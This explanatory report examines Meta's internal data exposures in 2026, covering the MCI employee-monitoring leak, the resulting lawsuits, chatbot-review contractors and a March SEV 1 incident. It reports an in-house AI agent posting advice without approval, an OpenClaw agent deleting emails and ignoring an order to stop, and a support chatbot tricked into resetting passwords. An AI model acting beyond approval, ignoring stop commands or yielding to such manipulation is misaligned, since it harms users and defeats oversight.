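| He opens it while checking which tables are exposed | Still a breach, because the table was open to everyone. Tom's reading adds little risk | The good-faith exception applies, as long as he doesn't misuse the chat or pass it on |
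| He opens it because he is curious about Dana | A more serious breach. Meta would probably have to report it, and to tell Niamh if the risk to her is high | The exception does not apply. Meta must notify her if reading the chat counts as acquiring it |

The last condition is uncertain because the California statute doesn't define "acquired". Tom has clearly acquired a chat if he downloads it, but a company could argue that he hasn't if he only reads it on his screen. This problem doesn't arise in New York, where the law covers unauthorized access as well as acquisition.

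The second row is also harder to apply in practice. Suppose Tom opens the table while looking for data to train a model, without knowing it contains chats. The California exception would probably protect Meta because he is acting for its purposes, even though nobody authorized him to read the messages. Under the DPC's interpretation, he is still an unauthorized employee with access to Niamh's health data.

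### Legal action since June

The only known lawsuit that mentions the exposure is mainly about layoffs. On July 13, 26 anonymous current and former employees sued Meta in federal court in Northern California. They allege that the company used AI systems to choose whom to lay off in May, and that those systems penalized people who had taken medical or family leave. HCAMag's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave* reports that the alleged inputs included keystroke and activity-monitoring data. The complaint also describes MCI.

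If Meta did use MCI data this way, it broke its promise not to use the recordings to assess performance. The data probably didn't play a large role in the layoffs, because Meta announced the recording only a month before them, although the complaint alleges that Meta deployed the program before announcing it. The complaint also alleges that the monitoring captured voice, video and location in some cases, which goes well beyond what Meta told staff. Recorded speech would be a simple explanation for the "transcriptions" in the exposed tables, but the allegations are unproven.

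Meta denies that AI chose whom to lay off. Black (2026), in *Wave of the Future*, quotes a declaration from a Meta personnel director that "human business leaders" made the decisions using documented, neutral criteria. On July 17, Judge William Orrick refused to temporarily block the layoffs. He found that the employees had little direct evidence of how Meta chose people, because they "were not in the rooms where it happened". But he also found that they had raised "serious questions going to the merits", according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. That is a lower standard than showing that they would probably win.

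Orrick was more skeptical at a hearing on August 24. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that Orrick thought the employees were unlikely to get a preliminary injunction and that their claims probably belonged in arbitration. No later ruling has been reported. The federal claims that HCAMag names concern leave, disability, pregnancy and discrimination, so a decision on them would not necessarily settle whether the recording or the exposure was lawful.

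Arbitration may also keep the most useful evidence private. Meta's employment agreements require employees to bring claims individually before an arbitrator. Orrick wrote that the employees would need to obtain evidence in arbitration, which could include records of how Meta used its monitoring data, to test the company's account. But Brian Markovitz, an employment lawyer who spoke to Black, expects such cases to end in confidential agreements that set little precedent. An employee who wanted to sue over the exposure itself would probably face the same obstacle.

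*Meta Pauses AI Employee Monitoring Program After Internal Data Leak*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident database, says the episode "can be considered a violation of rights". The entry is labeled as AI-generated, and the OECD says such entries do not represent its official views, so it has no legal weight.

Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reports that NOYB filed GDPR complaints against Scale AI in four European countries in October. NOYB alleges that trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while freelancers trained AI models on Scale AI's platform. Meta partly owns Scale AI, but the complaints do not concern MCI, and NOYB has not announced any that do.

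The DPC has not announced an inquiry into MCI either. It can take years to reach a decision, so its silence is weak evidence of what it will eventually do about the June exposure. On November 13 it announced an €11 million fine over the dating app Tinder, in an inquiry it had opened in January 2020 (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Meta first told the DPC about the stored passwords in March 2019, and the DPC reached its decision five and a half years later.

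## Earlier exposures of private data inside Meta

In March 2026 a Meta engineer followed mistaken advice from an AI agent and opened company and user data to colleagues without authorization. In August 2025 contract workers said they regularly saw names, phone numbers and selfies while reviewing conversations with Meta's chatbot.

### The AI agent's advice in March 2026

The March incident began when an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum and a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyze it. The Information, which saw internal communications and an incident report, reported that the agent then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The agent resembled OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can carry out tasks on a person's computer.

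The answer was partly wrong, and a second employee acted on it. Engineers could then open sensitive company and user data they weren't approved to see for almost two hours, according to Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, or over two hours, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta graded the incident SEV 1, its second most severe level. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) dates the incident to March 18, but that is probably when the press reported it, since the article behind the entry says it happened the week before.

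Nobody has published the question, the advice or the change that the second employee made. The change could have been an ordinary one. Suppose a nightly report fails because it lacks permission to read a table, and the agent suggests granting access to a group that happens to include every engineer. The report then runs, so the advice seems to have worked, and the employee has no obvious sign that thousands of colleagues can now read the table too.

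Tracy Clayton, who also spoke for Meta in June, told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". Clayton said the employee knew the answer came from a bot, as shown by a footer disclosing it and by the employee's own reply. Clayton added that the exposure would have been avoided if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better, or did other checks".

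This is compatible with The Information's account. The agent posted without approval, but the post didn't itself expose any data. The missing approval probably mattered less than the wrong advice. An engineer who reviewed the answer first might have caught the mistake, or might have posted it under their own name, giving the second employee even more reason to trust it.

Clayton's account does less to explain why so much data became visible. People sometimes follow bad advice, whether from an agent, a colleague or an outdated manual, and Meta's systems let one employee act on it with serious consequences. Bosworth's account of the June leak has the same weakness.

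Nik Kairinos, chief executive of the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent had not needed privileged access and "just needed a human to trust its output". Gidi Cohen of the security firm Bonfy.AI argued in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) that neither the engineer nor the agent had any lasting sense of who should see the data. Both men sell products in this area, but these points are sensible. Cohen's claim that traditional controls "don't help much" is less convincing, because requiring a second person to approve any change that opened sensitive data to a large group might have stopped the exposure, regardless of who suggested the change.

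Meta said that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that the company had no evidence of anyone exploiting the access or making the data public. Meta's denial is firmer than its June statement, in which it had "no indication at this time" of improper access. That may be justified, because investigators had only about two hours of logs to check. But most users would probably say that a company had mishandled their data if it gave unauthorized engineers access to it, even if none of them opened it. The denial also doesn't cover the company data.

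### The contractors who read chatbot conversations

Meta hires outside workers to read real conversations between users and its AI chatbot to improve the chatbot's answers. Business Insider spoke in August 2025 to four of these workers, who had found the work through Alignerr and Outlier, two platforms that recruit people to help train AI. Outlier belongs to Scale AI, which Meta partly owns.

*AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the workers repeatedly saw chats containing a user's name, phone number, email address, gender or hobbies. Two had seen selfies from users in the United States and India. Some users sent explicit photos.

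Users disclosed much of this themselves. They flirted with the chatbot or told it about their problems, and mentioned where they lived or worked. Meta warned them in its privacy policy against sharing such details, but that kind of warning is unlikely to stop somebody in the middle of an intimate conversation.

Documents that Business Insider reviewed showed that Meta itself sometimes gave contractors a user's name, location and hobbies alongside the chat, according to The Hans India's *Meta Contractors Accessed Private AI Chats Containing Personal Data*. Meta did this to make the chatbot's answers more personal. In one project, called PQPE, the AI was to tailor its replies to a user's earlier conversations or social media profile.

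Reviewers need some personal information for this kind of work. If a user asks what to do at the weekend and the chatbot suggests a climbing wall in Leeds, a reviewer can't tell whether the suggestion suits the user without knowing that they live in Leeds and like climbing. But the reviewer doesn't need the user's real name or phone number, and Meta could have replaced both with invented ones.

Shibu reports that one worker saw personal information in more than half of the thousands of chats they reviewed each week. The Hans India gives one worker's estimate, probably the same person's, as nearly 70 percent. Neither figure can be applied to Meta's chatbot as a whole, because someone assigned to a personalization project will see an unusual number of chats with personal details attached. Two of the workers, who had also done tasks for other companies, said Meta's were more likely to include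 personal information.

A journalist traced one sexually explicit chat to the user's real Facebook profile within minutes, using only the chat and a search. The journalist was a stranger to the user, whereas in the June leak, colleagues could most easily have recognized whose messages they were reading.

Meta did not deny that contractors saw personal data. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) quotes the company's fullest answer, which it gave to Fortune. A spokesperson said that Meta had "strict policies" on access, deliberately limited what contractors saw, and told them how to handle any personal information they came across. The spokesperson added that contractors on personalization projects "are permitted" to see certain personal information under Meta's published privacy policies and AI terms. Any unauthorized sharing or misuse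 would violate company policy.

The answer is coherent, since a company can restrict access to some details and not others. But Meta did not say which details it allowed, so outsiders can't tell whether a phone number shown to a reviewer was allowed or should have been removed.

No published account says that Meta stopped the reviews. Smith notes that in 2019 Meta had paused a similar practice, in which contractors transcribed users' audio chats. But human review for AI training continued in 2026. Fortune (2026) described contractors who labeled footage from Meta's smart glasses and saw users' credit card numbers and financial documents. Meta again cited its privacy policy and said that it filtered the data first. In one case, glasses left on a bedside table recorded the owner's partner, who had not consented. Colleagues abroad were in a similar position under MCI, because the tool captured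 their messages from somebody else's screen.

### How the cases compare with the June leak

| | Contractors, August 2025 | AI agent, March 2026 | MCI, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose data | Users of Meta's chatbot | Meta's users and the company itself | Recorded US employees and probably people who wrote to them |
| Who could see it | Contract workers assigned to review chats | Engineers without authorization | All employees |
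| Did Meta intend the access? | Yes for the chats, and for some personal details | No | No |
| Cause | Users shared details and Meta added others | An employee followed an agent's wrong advice | A researcher misplaced data, with permissions open to all |
| How it ended | Meta defended the practice, with no reported halt | Meta contained it after about two hours | A first fix failed, and Meta paused the program |

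The main difference is that Meta intended the contractors to read the chats but never intended ordinary employees to read the MCI recordings. Better permissions would therefore not have protected the chatbot's users, who needed Meta to remove more from the chats before passing them on. The contractor case counts as an exposure only to the extent that contractors saw details they didn't need for their work.

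It is also the case with the most confirmed reading of private data. A single contractor could read thousands of conversations in a week, whereas the only people publicly known to have read the data in the June leak are those who found and reported the problem. Authorized reading can be just as unwelcome as unauthorized reading to the people whose words were in the data, though an employee deciding how much to worry about the June leak might reasonably care more about the colleagues who could have looked.

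The March incident resembles the June leak much more closely, since in both cases Meta's own employees could open data that the company had meant to keep from them. Meta contained the March exposure in about two hours, whereas in June its first fix failed and some of the data apparently stayed open into the following week. Engineers can often reverse a recent change quickly once they know what it was, but in June they had to deal with tens of thousands of tables.

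Even so, Meta graded the March exposure as more serious than the June one, which was a SEV 2. The most obvious reason is that the March exposure involved user data, for which a company answers to regulators and the public. It may also have involved more data, or engineers may have set the grade while the data was still accessible. Without Meta's criteria, the grades can't show that the company took employees' privacy less seriously than users'.

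### Whether the cases form a pattern

The staff petition cited the March incident before the June leak. Landymore also mentioned the March incident after the leak, writing that the leak was "not the only recent security blunder at Meta".

In all three cases, private data was available to a large number of people working for Meta. The March and June exposures have more in common, because each time one employee's mistake opened sensitive data to many colleagues and no other safeguard prevented it. The password case resembles both, since employees could read data that should have been unreadable to them. The contractor case resembles June in a different way, because Meta passed along people's conversations for AI development with sensitive details still in them.

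The causes differ enough that no single fix would have prevented all three exposures. Replacing names and phone numbers in chats would have helped the chatbot's users but made no difference in March. Requiring a second approval for permission changes might have prevented the March exposure, but it could have missed the June one if the researcher created new tables that were open from the start. Giving copies the same restrictions as their source would have addressed that problem. It wouldn't have kept the contractors from seeing the chats, which Meta had authorized them to read.

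It is also hard to say whether Meta is worse than its competitors. Smith notes that reports in 2019 found contractors for Apple, Amazon and Microsoft listening to sensitive voice recordings. According to The Decoder, an agent's code changes contributed to a 13-hour outage of one Amazon Web Services tool in December 2025. Meta's internal incidents may look more frequent partly because its employees send so many screenshots to reporters, and a company whose staff leak less could have just as many.

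The evidence suggests that Meta gives many people access to sensitive data, which makes its mistakes more serious. Apart from the two contractors who had worked for other companies, little in these cases shows that Meta makes such mistakes unusually often.

Krebs on Security (2026) reported that outsiders hijacked Instagram accounts at the end of May 2026 by tricking Meta's support chatbot into resetting passwords. Because the attack came from outside Meta, it was a different kind of failure from the cases in this section.

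In the March incident, the agent only gave advice, and a person still had to carry it out. MCI was supposed to help Meta build agents that operate software themselves. An agent that can click through a permissions page could make the same mistake without anyone in between, and Meta could no longer answer that an engineer should have checked. In February, Summer Yue, a Meta executive who works on AI safety, had already described giving an OpenClaw agent control of her computer. It began deleting her emails and did not stop when she told it to.
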